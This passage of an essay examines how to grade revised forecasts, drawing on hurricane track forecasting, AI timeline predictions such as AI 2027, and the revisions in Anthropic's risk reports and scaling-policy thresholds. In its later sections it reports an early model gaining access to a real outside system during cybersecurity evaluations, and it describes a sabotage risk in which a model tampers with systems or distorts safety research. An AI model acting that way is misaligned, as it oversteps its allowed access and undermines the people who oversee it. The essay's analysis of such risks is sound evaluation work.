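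This seems to conflict with the finding that Metaculus questions with more movement had worse scores, but those questions differed greatly in difficulty, while the hurricane study compared similar forecasts of similar events. The hurricane study is therefore a better guide to whether a jump is itself a warning sign, although its 139 cases from three seasons are too few to rule out a weak link.

### Should forecasters smooth a storm's track?

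When the models suddenly move a storm's predicted landfall, hurricane forecasters often move the official track only part of the way to avoid the "windshield-wiper effect", in which the track swings one way and then back. Australian forecasters told Griffiths, Foley and colleagues that they were reluctant to change a published forecast if they might have to change it back.

The case for smoothing forecasts is partly about trust. In a survey that Richardson cites, US National Weather Service staff who coordinate warnings said that inconsistent forecasts were a key problem and damaged credibility. Reversals also cost money if a city has already started to evacuate or a company has moved its ships. Richardson describes a simulation by McLay in which decision-makers who used jumpier forecasts had the highest total costs. This is a good argument for building steadier forecasting systems, but a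 weaker one for smoothing the output of a given system, because smoothing can withhold information people need.

A forecaster can move only part of the way toward a new model run without smoothing in this sense. Suppose yesterday's run put landfall at mile 0 of a coast and today's puts it at mile 100. If the two runs are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best estimate is mile 50, and a forecaster who publishes that has used all the evidence. If she publishes mile 25 because she fears having to reverse the change later, she is hedging in Murphy and Epstein's sense, and she should expect her next forecast to move another 25 miles in the same direction.

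The harm from holding back 25 miles would be hard to see in yearly averages. If the typical (root-mean-square) error of an honest forecast were 85 miles, smoothing would raise it only to about 89. But most of the harm would come in the few cases where the storm really had changed course, because people in its new path would hear about it later than they could have.

The available evidence suggests that the Center loses little accuracy on average by keeping its forecasts steady. Cangialosi and colleagues compared official Atlantic forecasts from 2023–25 with an average of several models. At about 96 and 120 hours, the official forecasts were similarly accurate and changed less from one issue to the next. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were also steadier, but the model average was equally or slightly more accurate. These figures don't show whether the forecasters removed noise,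 responded late to real new information, or did some of each. To find out, someone could test whether one change in the official track predicts the next.

In Australia, automated forecasts were steadier than human ones. *Flip‐Flop Index*, a later paper on the same measure, reports that forecasters avoided automated guidance because they thought it was unstable, yet the automated forecasts of the chance of rain were often more stable than the official ones. For winter wind direction in southern Australia, forecast one to three days ahead, Griffiths, Loveday and colleagues found that the index exceeded 30 degrees in 2.5% of official series and 0.5% of automated ones. The automated forecasts, which blend many models, were also slightly more accurate. Combining more sources therefore seems a better way to reduce jumpiness than delaying revisions. Richardson and colleagues also recommend combining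 models.

### When is it worth waiting for the next forecast?

Someone who has to prepare for a hurricane can act now or wait for a better forecast. Regnier and Harr (2006) argue that this choice depends on both today's probability and how much the forecast is likely to change.

Suppose a port has a 30% chance of a direct hit, which would cause 100 units of damage that preparation would prevent. Preparing today costs 20, and preparing tomorrow, in a hurry, costs 30. A manager who looks only at today's forecast will prepare now, because 20 is less than the expected damage of 30. But if tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 55% or 5%, waiting is better, because she will pay 30 to prepare in the first case and accept an expected loss of 5 in the second, an average of 17.5. If tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 35% or 25%, waiting costs 27.5 on average, so she should prepare today.

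Smoothing can make this calculation wrong. Suppose the forecaster moves the published number only halfway to the new estimate, so that tomorrow it will be 42.5% or 17.5%. A manager who takes these numbers at face value will expect waiting to cost 23.75, so she will prepare today at a cost of 20. With an honest forecast, waiting would have cost her 17.5 on average.

Regnier's *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* proposes publishing an "information forecast", an estimate of how good future forecasts will be at each point in time. It could be as simple as the average past error at each lead time, or depend on the storm, for example on how much the models disagree. Richardson and colleagues report that the ensemble's average position in a 120-hour forecast typically moves 80–90 km to one side or the other of the storm's path in the next update, 12 hours later.

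AI developers could publish something similar by stating before a test how each possible result would change their risk rating. A regulator could then judge whether to act now or wait, given how much harder it would be to restrict a model after release.

### What would work for AI risk?

Graders of AI risk forecasts could easily copy some of the Center's habits. They could grade forecasts separately by lead time, so that one made four years before a deadline is compared only with others made about four years before. They could also compare every forecast with a simple baseline, such as the assumption that recent progress continues at the same rate. They would have to calculate the baseline with the data available on the day of the forecast, since a trend line fitted afterwards would be unfairly accurate. In a year of surprisingly fast progress, the baseline would help to show whether a forecaster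 did badly or the task was hard for everyone, as it did for wind speeds in 2025.

The third habit is to keep every original forecast. When Anthropic amended its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview after three days, a grader following the Center's rule would have graded the first version and treated the amendment as a separate revision. Archives also help forecasters describe their uncertainty. The Center draws a cone around each predicted track, wide enough to have contained two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the cone's radius is 39 nautical miles at 24 hours and 200 at 120 hours.

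No one who forecasts AI developments can yet draw such a cone from experience. The Center's averages for 2020–24 include 1,824 Atlantic cases at 12 hours and 531 at 120 hours. Many of these cases overlap because they come from the same storm, but together they cover five seasons. Someone who forecasts the arrival of one AI milestone every three months for five years will have 20 forecasts and at most one outcome. Hurricane forecasters also learn within five days how accurate each forecast was, so they can correct a bias during the same season. Someone forecasting AI may have the same bias for years before an outcome reveals it.

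Hurricanes also don't respond to forecasts. If a developer rates a model as dangerous and then adds safeguards or delays its release, the lack of an incident may make an accurate warning look like a false alarm. The Center largely avoids this problem by grading forecasts of the storm's position and wind speed rather than deaths, which good warnings reduce. A grader of AI risk could similarly score forecasts of what a model can do in tests, or ask for the probability of an incident if nobody takes further precautions. But if people do take precautions, the conditional forecast will never resolve. Even forecasts of abilities can affect the result, because a prediction of rapid progress may attract investment or lead a government to slow development.

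## How have repeatedly revised forecasts of AI capabilities fared?

AI forecasting has no record comparable to the hurricane archive. The closest is that of the AI Futures Project, whose members have published new dates every few months since April 2025 and explained most of the changes. The milestones they forecast haven't arrived yet. Many smaller forecasts about AI, including a few about dangerous capabilities, have resolved, and most underestimated how fast AI would improve.

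### From 2027 to 2030 and back

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The table gives the medians of two authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which would match or beat the best human experts at almost everything. The dates up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

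| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Two versions of a model put superhuman coding in 2027 and 2028; Lifland added a margin for error |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
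| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding by AI agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods using programmers' speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across authors) | Same range | METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress |

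Several newspapers reported the January dates as a retreat. The AI Futures Project objected that these reports compared the old most likely year, 2027, with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. When a forecaster thinks an event could take decades, her median is usually later than her most likely year, so a grader has to check whether each published number is a median or a most likely year.

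The event being forecast also changed. Until August 2026, Lifland and colleagues hadn't agreed whether to allow for government action that slows AI down. They then decided that all their forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who had been allowing for regulation would have to move her dates earlier, even if she had learned nothing new about AI.

Kokotajlo's record goes back further than the table. His median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Between 2018 and November 2026 he changed it eleven times, moving it earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. If each change were equally likely to go either way, regardless of the one before, there would be two or fewer reversals about 5% of the time. This looks a little like the forecaster who moves only halfway to her new belief each time, and it might mean that he took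 in news slowly.

The evidence for that is weak. The oldest numbers are reconstructions, and one of the changes may only be rounding. People who search a series of forecasts for patterns also tend to find them. Forecast dates naturally move later as time passes without the event happening, although in the simplest case this would explain only one of the three and a half years that Kokotajlo added between January 2025 and January 2026.

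### Where the changes came from

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for an Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The AI Futures Project lists two important changes to Kokotajlo's inputs. He cut the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had continued the recent fast trend. He also cut the 80%-reliability horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

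A rough calculation separates the effects of the faster doubling and the lower requirement. The 80% horizon reached three hours that April (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If a working year is 2,000 hours, an Automated Coder was 11 doublings away under the old requirement and 9.4 under the new one. If each doubling takes the same time, the two changes together bring the date forward by about 23 months. The faster doubling accounts for 14 to 16 months and the lower requirement for 6 to 9. In Kokotajlo's full model, where doublings speed up, the date moved by about a year and a half. A grader can check the doubling time within months, but nobody can check the requirement until an Automated Coder exists.

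In August, Lifland and colleagues switched to a method they preferred, based on "uplift", the number of times faster AI makes programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, and a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff had suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he chose 5 partly out of deference to colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have given November 2027.

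He was also somewhat more confident because three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

The group changed its mind in November because of an estimate from METR. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, more than even their most aggressive model had predicted as likely. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2, so the result that counted against the old model is itself an uncertain estimate.

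The group then tried several ways to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the old model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. But this last method relies on rare runs of a model that had just failed, for reasons the group could not identify with confidence.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. METR's report is about AI automating AI research, but people who expect superintelligence to take longer mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. Perhaps they doubt it because data from other fields is hard to collect. METR's evidence gives them no reason to change their minds about that step. Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's growing supply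 of computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

Many other forecasters revised their forecasts at the same time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, covered these revisions, including the forecasting group Sentinel's move from 2031 to about 2028 as its date for superhuman AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives more examples, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, as well as many sceptics. If they all reacted to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond it, and they will all be wrong if METR's estimate is too high.

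### How the project grades its own scenario

The project also checks the near-term predictions in *AI 2027*. It divides actual progress by predicted progress for each one, so a result of 1 means progress is on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

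The overall grade depends on how the grader weights the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first and found that progress had run at 58–66% of the predicted pace, which they summarised as 65%. When they averaged the 15 individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They had good reasons not to let the seven predictions about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, dominate the result. Still, the choice of weights affected the grade as much as six months of new data, which raised it from 65% to about 75%.

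In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. But they had removed some old predictions from the evaluation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but not for grading the scenario. A grader would keep the original set and report both scores.

The scenario was less accurate about politics and competition. In it, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at zero to two months. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but this did not appear to have happened by August.

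### One grading with three endings

The longest archived series of AI forecasts are about milestones that have not yet been reached. The grading method from Taggart and colleagues replaces any date after the cutoff with the cutoff. If graded this way today, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates would both get a perfect score of zero, as would a forecast of 2070. The first penalties will come in mid-2027, for the medians of 2027 that Kokotajlo gave from late 2022 to January 2025.

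A grader can still work out beforehand how the verdict would depend on the outcome. Suppose she scores the forecast dates in effect each month from April 2025 to October 2026, weights the months equally, and sets the penalty as the gap in years between the median and the true arrival date. She also needs a simple trend baseline. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculates that METR's time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

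METR put this horizon at about one hour in March 2025. If the baseline forecast is that the milestone will arrive when the horizon reaches one working year, the horizon must double 11 times. That would happen in late 2030 at the 2024 rate, or in spring 2029 at the 2025 rate, which Greenblatt published in August. The baseline therefore moves earlier in August 2025, just as Kokotajlo and Lifland were moving their forecasts later.

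| Average error in years | If it arrives at the start of 2028 | If it arrives in mid-2030 | If it arrives at the start of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Lifland | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Trend baseline | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Kokotajlo's April 2025 date, never revised | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Kokotajlo does better than Lifland if the milestone arrives in 2028 or 2030, but much worse if it arrives in 2034. He does not meaningfully beat the baseline, since the two are within 0.1 years of each other in every column. His revisions will have halved his error if the milestone arrives in mid-2030, but he would have done much better to keep his April 2025 date if it arrives at the start of 2028.

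Scoring each lead time separately gives a different picture. The next table assumes that the milestone arrives at the start of 2028.

| Forecast issued | Lead time | Kokotajlo's error | Lifland's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 33 months | 0.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.8 years |
| January 2026 | 24 months | 3.0 years | 7.0 years | 1.3 years |
| April 2026 | 21 months | 1.5 years | 5.5 years | 1.3 years |

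With this ending, Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast clearly beats the baseline and his January 2026 forecast clearly loses to it, but the equal-weighted average hides both results. If the milestone instead arrives in mid-2030, Lifland's April 2025 forecast is off by one year and Kokotajlo's by two, even though Lifland does much worse on average.

None of this would settle who is the better forecaster, because the 19 months share one outcome and so amount to one result per person. The baseline also has an unfair advantage, since anyone who designs it after seeing how fast AI progressed can choose a rule that scores well. Graders should therefore publish their baselines when the forecasts begin. This baseline is fairly insensitive to one choice, as requiring three working years instead of one would push its later date back by only seven months.

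### Forecasts that have resolved

In a 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and biosecurity experts when AI would match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Most expected this dangerous capability after 2030, but tests soon indicated that a model released in April 2025 already had it.

The experts had also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained this ability. Their forecast of the ability was badly wrong, but their forecast of the harm is almost impossible to grade, because a year without such an epidemic favours 0.3% over 1.5% by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1. A grader can still check whether the experts were consistent. An expert who still believed her conditional forecast should have raised her estimate to about 1.5% after the test results,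 unless new safeguards gave her a reason not to.

AI developers sometimes forecast when they will cross their own danger thresholds, though rarely with a firm date. In February 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to become able to help novices create known biological threats "in the near future". In July, it began treating a model as having reached its "High" level for biology. Also that February, Anthropic said its next model might well need stronger safeguards, and it introduced them in May. Both forecasts look good, but OpenAI's "in the near future" could have looked just as good if the threshold had taken two years to reach. The developers also decided for themselves when the thresholds had been crossed, and both acted partly as a precaution, before they were sure. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb for company leaders' forecasts in general, that whatever they said would happen in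 six months tended to take six to 18 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Todd joined it in August 2025 and compared his own and others' forecasts with events up to October 2026.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics: 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
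| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test: 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
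| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054 (median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey) | September 2026 |

The last row refers to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI. That is probably right, but his comparison exaggerates the case because, in October 2026, forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low, while hardly any could have proved too high. His own forecast that the leading companies would have revenue of $225 billion a year may turn out to be far too high, but it can't count as a miss until the year is over.

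A survey with one closing date avoids this bias. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions about the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the results. Respondents overestimated the best SWE-bench Verified score, expecting 88% when the best system got 81%, but underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. The FrontierMath miss is too large for this bias to explain, but progress has not beaten forecasts on every measure.

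OpenAI announced its o3 model while this survey was open, so the organisers could compare forecasts from before and after the news. This comparison is less informative than a true series of revisions, because the people who answered in January may have differed from those who answered in December. Asking the same people twice would have shown how much each person's forecast changed and whether it became more accurate.

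In a 2023 review, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. That is somewhat better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but worse than the site's time-averaged 0.126 across all topics. The AI questions may have been harder, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 70% sure of every answer would expect a score of 0.21. With 64 questions, chance alone could also move that forecaster's score by 0.05 in either direction. The community's score predates nearly all of the progress in the table above, so it is weak evidence of how well the community would do today.

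### Can short-term indicators stand in for the distant event?

If the important event is years away, a grader can score forecasts of things that resolve sooner, such as benchmark results, revenue and time horizons. The AI Futures Project does a version of this when it checks its scenario, then converts the measured pace into a new date. In August 2026, progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% implied early 2028.

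The main advantage of indicator questions is that they produce many outcomes, so forecasters who answer 50 a year will soon have records that distinguish careful forecasters from careless ones. Todd's account also suggests that people learn from the feedback. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as tiny, although in the early stages it usually represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

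Indicators become less useful over time, though. A FrontierMath score of 94% leaves almost no room to measure further progress, so forecasters have to move to a new test whose difficulty they don't know. *AI 2027* contained no predictions for many benchmarks its authors now consider important, because those benchmarks didn't exist yet. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect time horizons to become harder to measure as AI improves.

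People who agree about an indicator can disagree about what it implies. Tadepalli largely accepts METR's findings about Anthropic but still doubts the date that Lifland and colleagues derived from them. Scoring both sides on how well they predicted METR's number would not show who is right about superintelligence.

A grader can measure how much an indicator matters to a forecaster by asking for conditional forecasts beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2030. She thinks a benchmark has a 50% chance of reaching a certain level next year, and says she would move to 60% if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Her expected belief movement, measured as the squared change in her forecast, is 0.2² = 0.04. Her total uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so she expects the benchmark result to remove only a sixth of it.

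The grader can reasonably use this calculation to choose indicators. An indicator that would settle a sixth of the question for both sides of a dispute, and shift their views in the same direction, deserves more weight than one that would barely change either side's view.

Few forecasters publish numbers like these. The AI Futures Project comes fairly close, because its model is public and anyone can enter new values to see how the dates change. But its forecasters adjust the model's output by judgement. In January 2026, for example, Lifland's own date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his date for AI that surpasses top experts was a year and a half earlier than the model's.

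### From benchmarks to harm

A forecaster who predicts benchmarks well might still be poor at predicting harm. For AI to cause an epidemic, it has to be capable of helping, someone has to want to use it that way, the developer's safeguards have to fail, and the attacker has to succeed at everything AI can't do. Skill at forecasting benchmarks helps mainly in predicting the first condition.

The available evidence suggests that forecasting AI capabilities and forecasting other events are partly separate skills. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, yet Todd finds that they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. The forecasters who missed the progress in mathematics mostly expected, correctly, that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. *AI 2027* did better on capabilities than on how governments would respond. Its team regards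 its forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion as the largest error, but suspects that it chose a poor survey to measure this.

Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post about the coming years is the best example of a forecast that turned out well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who read the post without checking its date could have mistaken it for a slightly garbled history. That is impressive for one person, but it is a single case, and people noticed the post because it had turned out well.

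Forecasts of the harms themselves differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that its experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts these figures with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The experts' figures imply a risk of very roughly 0.08% a year both before and after 2030. That rate is surprisingly flat for a period in which AI should become far more capable, unless the experts expect safeguards to improve just as fast. Forecasters who have been underestimating capabilities should at least check whether their risk estimates assume the same slow progress.

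The institute has also started a dashboard on which a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks and updates its forecasts almost in real time. Frequent updating will produce plenty of data for the tests that use only revisions, but it could also produce a lot of noise. A rational forecaster who starts at 2% should expect total belief movement of 0.0196. If the dashboard's forecast moved by half a percentage point every day, it would reach that total in a little over two years, more than two decades before 2050.

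To test whether skill at predicting benchmark results carries over to predicting harms, researchers could ask the same people about benchmarks and about smaller harms that happen often enough to compare with forecasts, such as thefts committed using AI agents or dangerous incidents that developers report. If the people who predicted the benchmarks best also predicted those harms best, at the same lead times and after allowing for general forecasting ability, their views on larger harms would deserve more weight. This would still require extrapolating from smaller harms to catastrophes, which depend on rare failures that the smaller cases may never reveal.

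## Can an AI developer's own risk rating be graded?

AI developers know more about their own models than outside forecasters do, but they usually describe risks in words, while forecasters give dates and percentages. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good test case because the company rated largely the same risk four times between October 2025 and August 2026 and gave reasons each time.

### From "very low" to "low"

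In February 2026, Anthropic rated four categories of catastrophic risk. One was "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could distort the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible", based mainly on Claude Opus 4.6.

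The next full report, published on 14 August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and now rated the risk "low". The report focused on Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

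Anthropic's explanation for the change is unusual because the company kept its argument but had less confidence in it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company as citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" and adding that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

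Doubt about the argument behind a rating can be a good reason to raise it. Suppose an argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is badly flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times what the argument implies. If Anthropic reasoned like this, "low" was its honest belief, but if it still believed "very low" and chose "low" to avoid blame, it was hedging. Outsiders can't tell which from the published report.

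The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the eight claims in Anthropic's argument is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it could not have been "very low" if the words meant the same thing throughout.

The August rise followed an earlier one in April, when Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Someone who tracked only the main label would have missed the earlier rise.

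### Did Anthropic correct a mistake?

The August report does correct one of February's ratings, the one for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low".

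The Next Web also reports that an AI model screened the conversations for misuse and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic was still right to raise the rating, because the risk had been higher than it thought, even if nobody took advantage of it.

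The weapons rating is a revision in the strict sense because it covers the same models in the same period. The misalignment rating is part of a rolling series because it covers new models in a new period, so its change from "very low" to "low" doesn't by itself mean that February's rating was wrong.

However, the reason Anthropic gave for the change applies to February too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real outside system in January 2026, before the February rating. Anthropic found out only in August. If incidents like this justified less trust in the argument in August, they would have justified less trust in February too. Only Anthropic can determine whether that would have been enough to change the rating, by rating February's models again with what it knows now.

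A developer could do this routinely. The table uses invented figures for the yearly risk of some catastrophe and changes one thing at a time.

| What the developer rates | Yearly risk | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| February's models, as published in February | 0.10% | |
| February's models, with August's evidence | 0.30% | New evidence |
| August's models, with February's safeguards | 0.60% | New models |
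| August's models, with August's safeguards | 0.40% | New safeguards |
| The same, under August's definition | 0.35% | New definition |

The first and last figures show only that the risk rose by 0.25 points. The full table shows that February's rating was too low by 0.20 points, that the new models raised the risk considerably, and that better safeguards offset part of that increase. Only the 0.20 points count against the February forecast. The developer should fix the order of the steps in advance, because a different order can give each cause a different share of the change.

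### Thresholds that move

When a risk rating changes, a change in definitions is the easiest cause to overlook. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the date the August report assesses. The table compares the two versions.

| Danger | Threshold in version 3.0 | Threshold in version 3.4 |
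|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps a team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | A model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists in making weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 |
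| Sabotage or misalignment | Models with enough access and ability that they could plausibly carry out sabotage | The same description under a new name |

It is hard to say whether the new threshold for automated research is stricter. The old one was based on what a model could do, measured against a fixed period of history. Under the new one, Anthropic has to observe or expect the pace of progress to double, relative both to the pace it would expect without much help from AI and to the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Double that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, so a 27-fold gain, which is one and a half times the normal pace, would not count.

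The weapons threshold now covers less damaging weapons, but a model has to contribute much more to meet it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help to the relevant attackers, but says they don't meet the new threshold. Under February's wording, that much help could have been enough, depending on how destructive the weapons were.

For misalignment, the policy's description stayed the same, but the reports' definitions seem to have changed. In February, Anthropic listed "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among the possible causes of sabotage. The August definition leaves out honest mistakes, as thezvi reads it. If so, Anthropic gave a narrower danger a higher rating in August, and the like-for-like rise was probably larger than the wording of the ratings suggests.

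Critics and developers disagree about when a threshold should change. In thezvi's view, developers will probably rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, but they should honour the original anyway, because a commitment means little if they can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. But thezvi also accepts that developers will never write a strict rule if they can never loosen it. A grader can ask the developer to report its results under both the old and the new wording for one cycle, without having to settle the disagreement. This takes little extra work when the tests are the same.

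### One review in two versions

METR's work on the February report shows how readers benefit when an assessor keeps the original. METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five at first gave answers other than "unlikely". After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

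In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five survey respondents as a no, though that person had never directly answered the question. Anthropic planned to correct this, so METR wrote a second review based on how it expected the corrected report to read. That review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, drops the objection but describes it in an appendix. METR published both reviews and told readers to prefer the original. Without the original, a reader would see a reasonably accurate survey summary and never learn that an outsider had to point out the error.

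In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March texts of Anthropic's sabotage report.

The updated review also judges Anthropic's conclusion separately from its reasoning. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a field of research. A grader who looked only at outcomes would give Anthropic full marks. METR's approach gives Anthropic credit for the conclusion but much less for the reasoning, and the quality of the reasoning is a better guide to whether the next rating will be right.

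The survey's weakest point was its scale. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen employees who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but rechecking only the alarming answers corrects overestimates of risk but not underestimates.

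If a developer can block outside reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than the average. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review of the February report. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August argument from Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in either case. METR was allowed to tell people that the February review was under way, so people could have noticed if it never appeared. By November, METR had much more access to non-public data for its review of the August section on automated research, and Anthropic's stated right was to redact non-public information.

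### Ten quiet years

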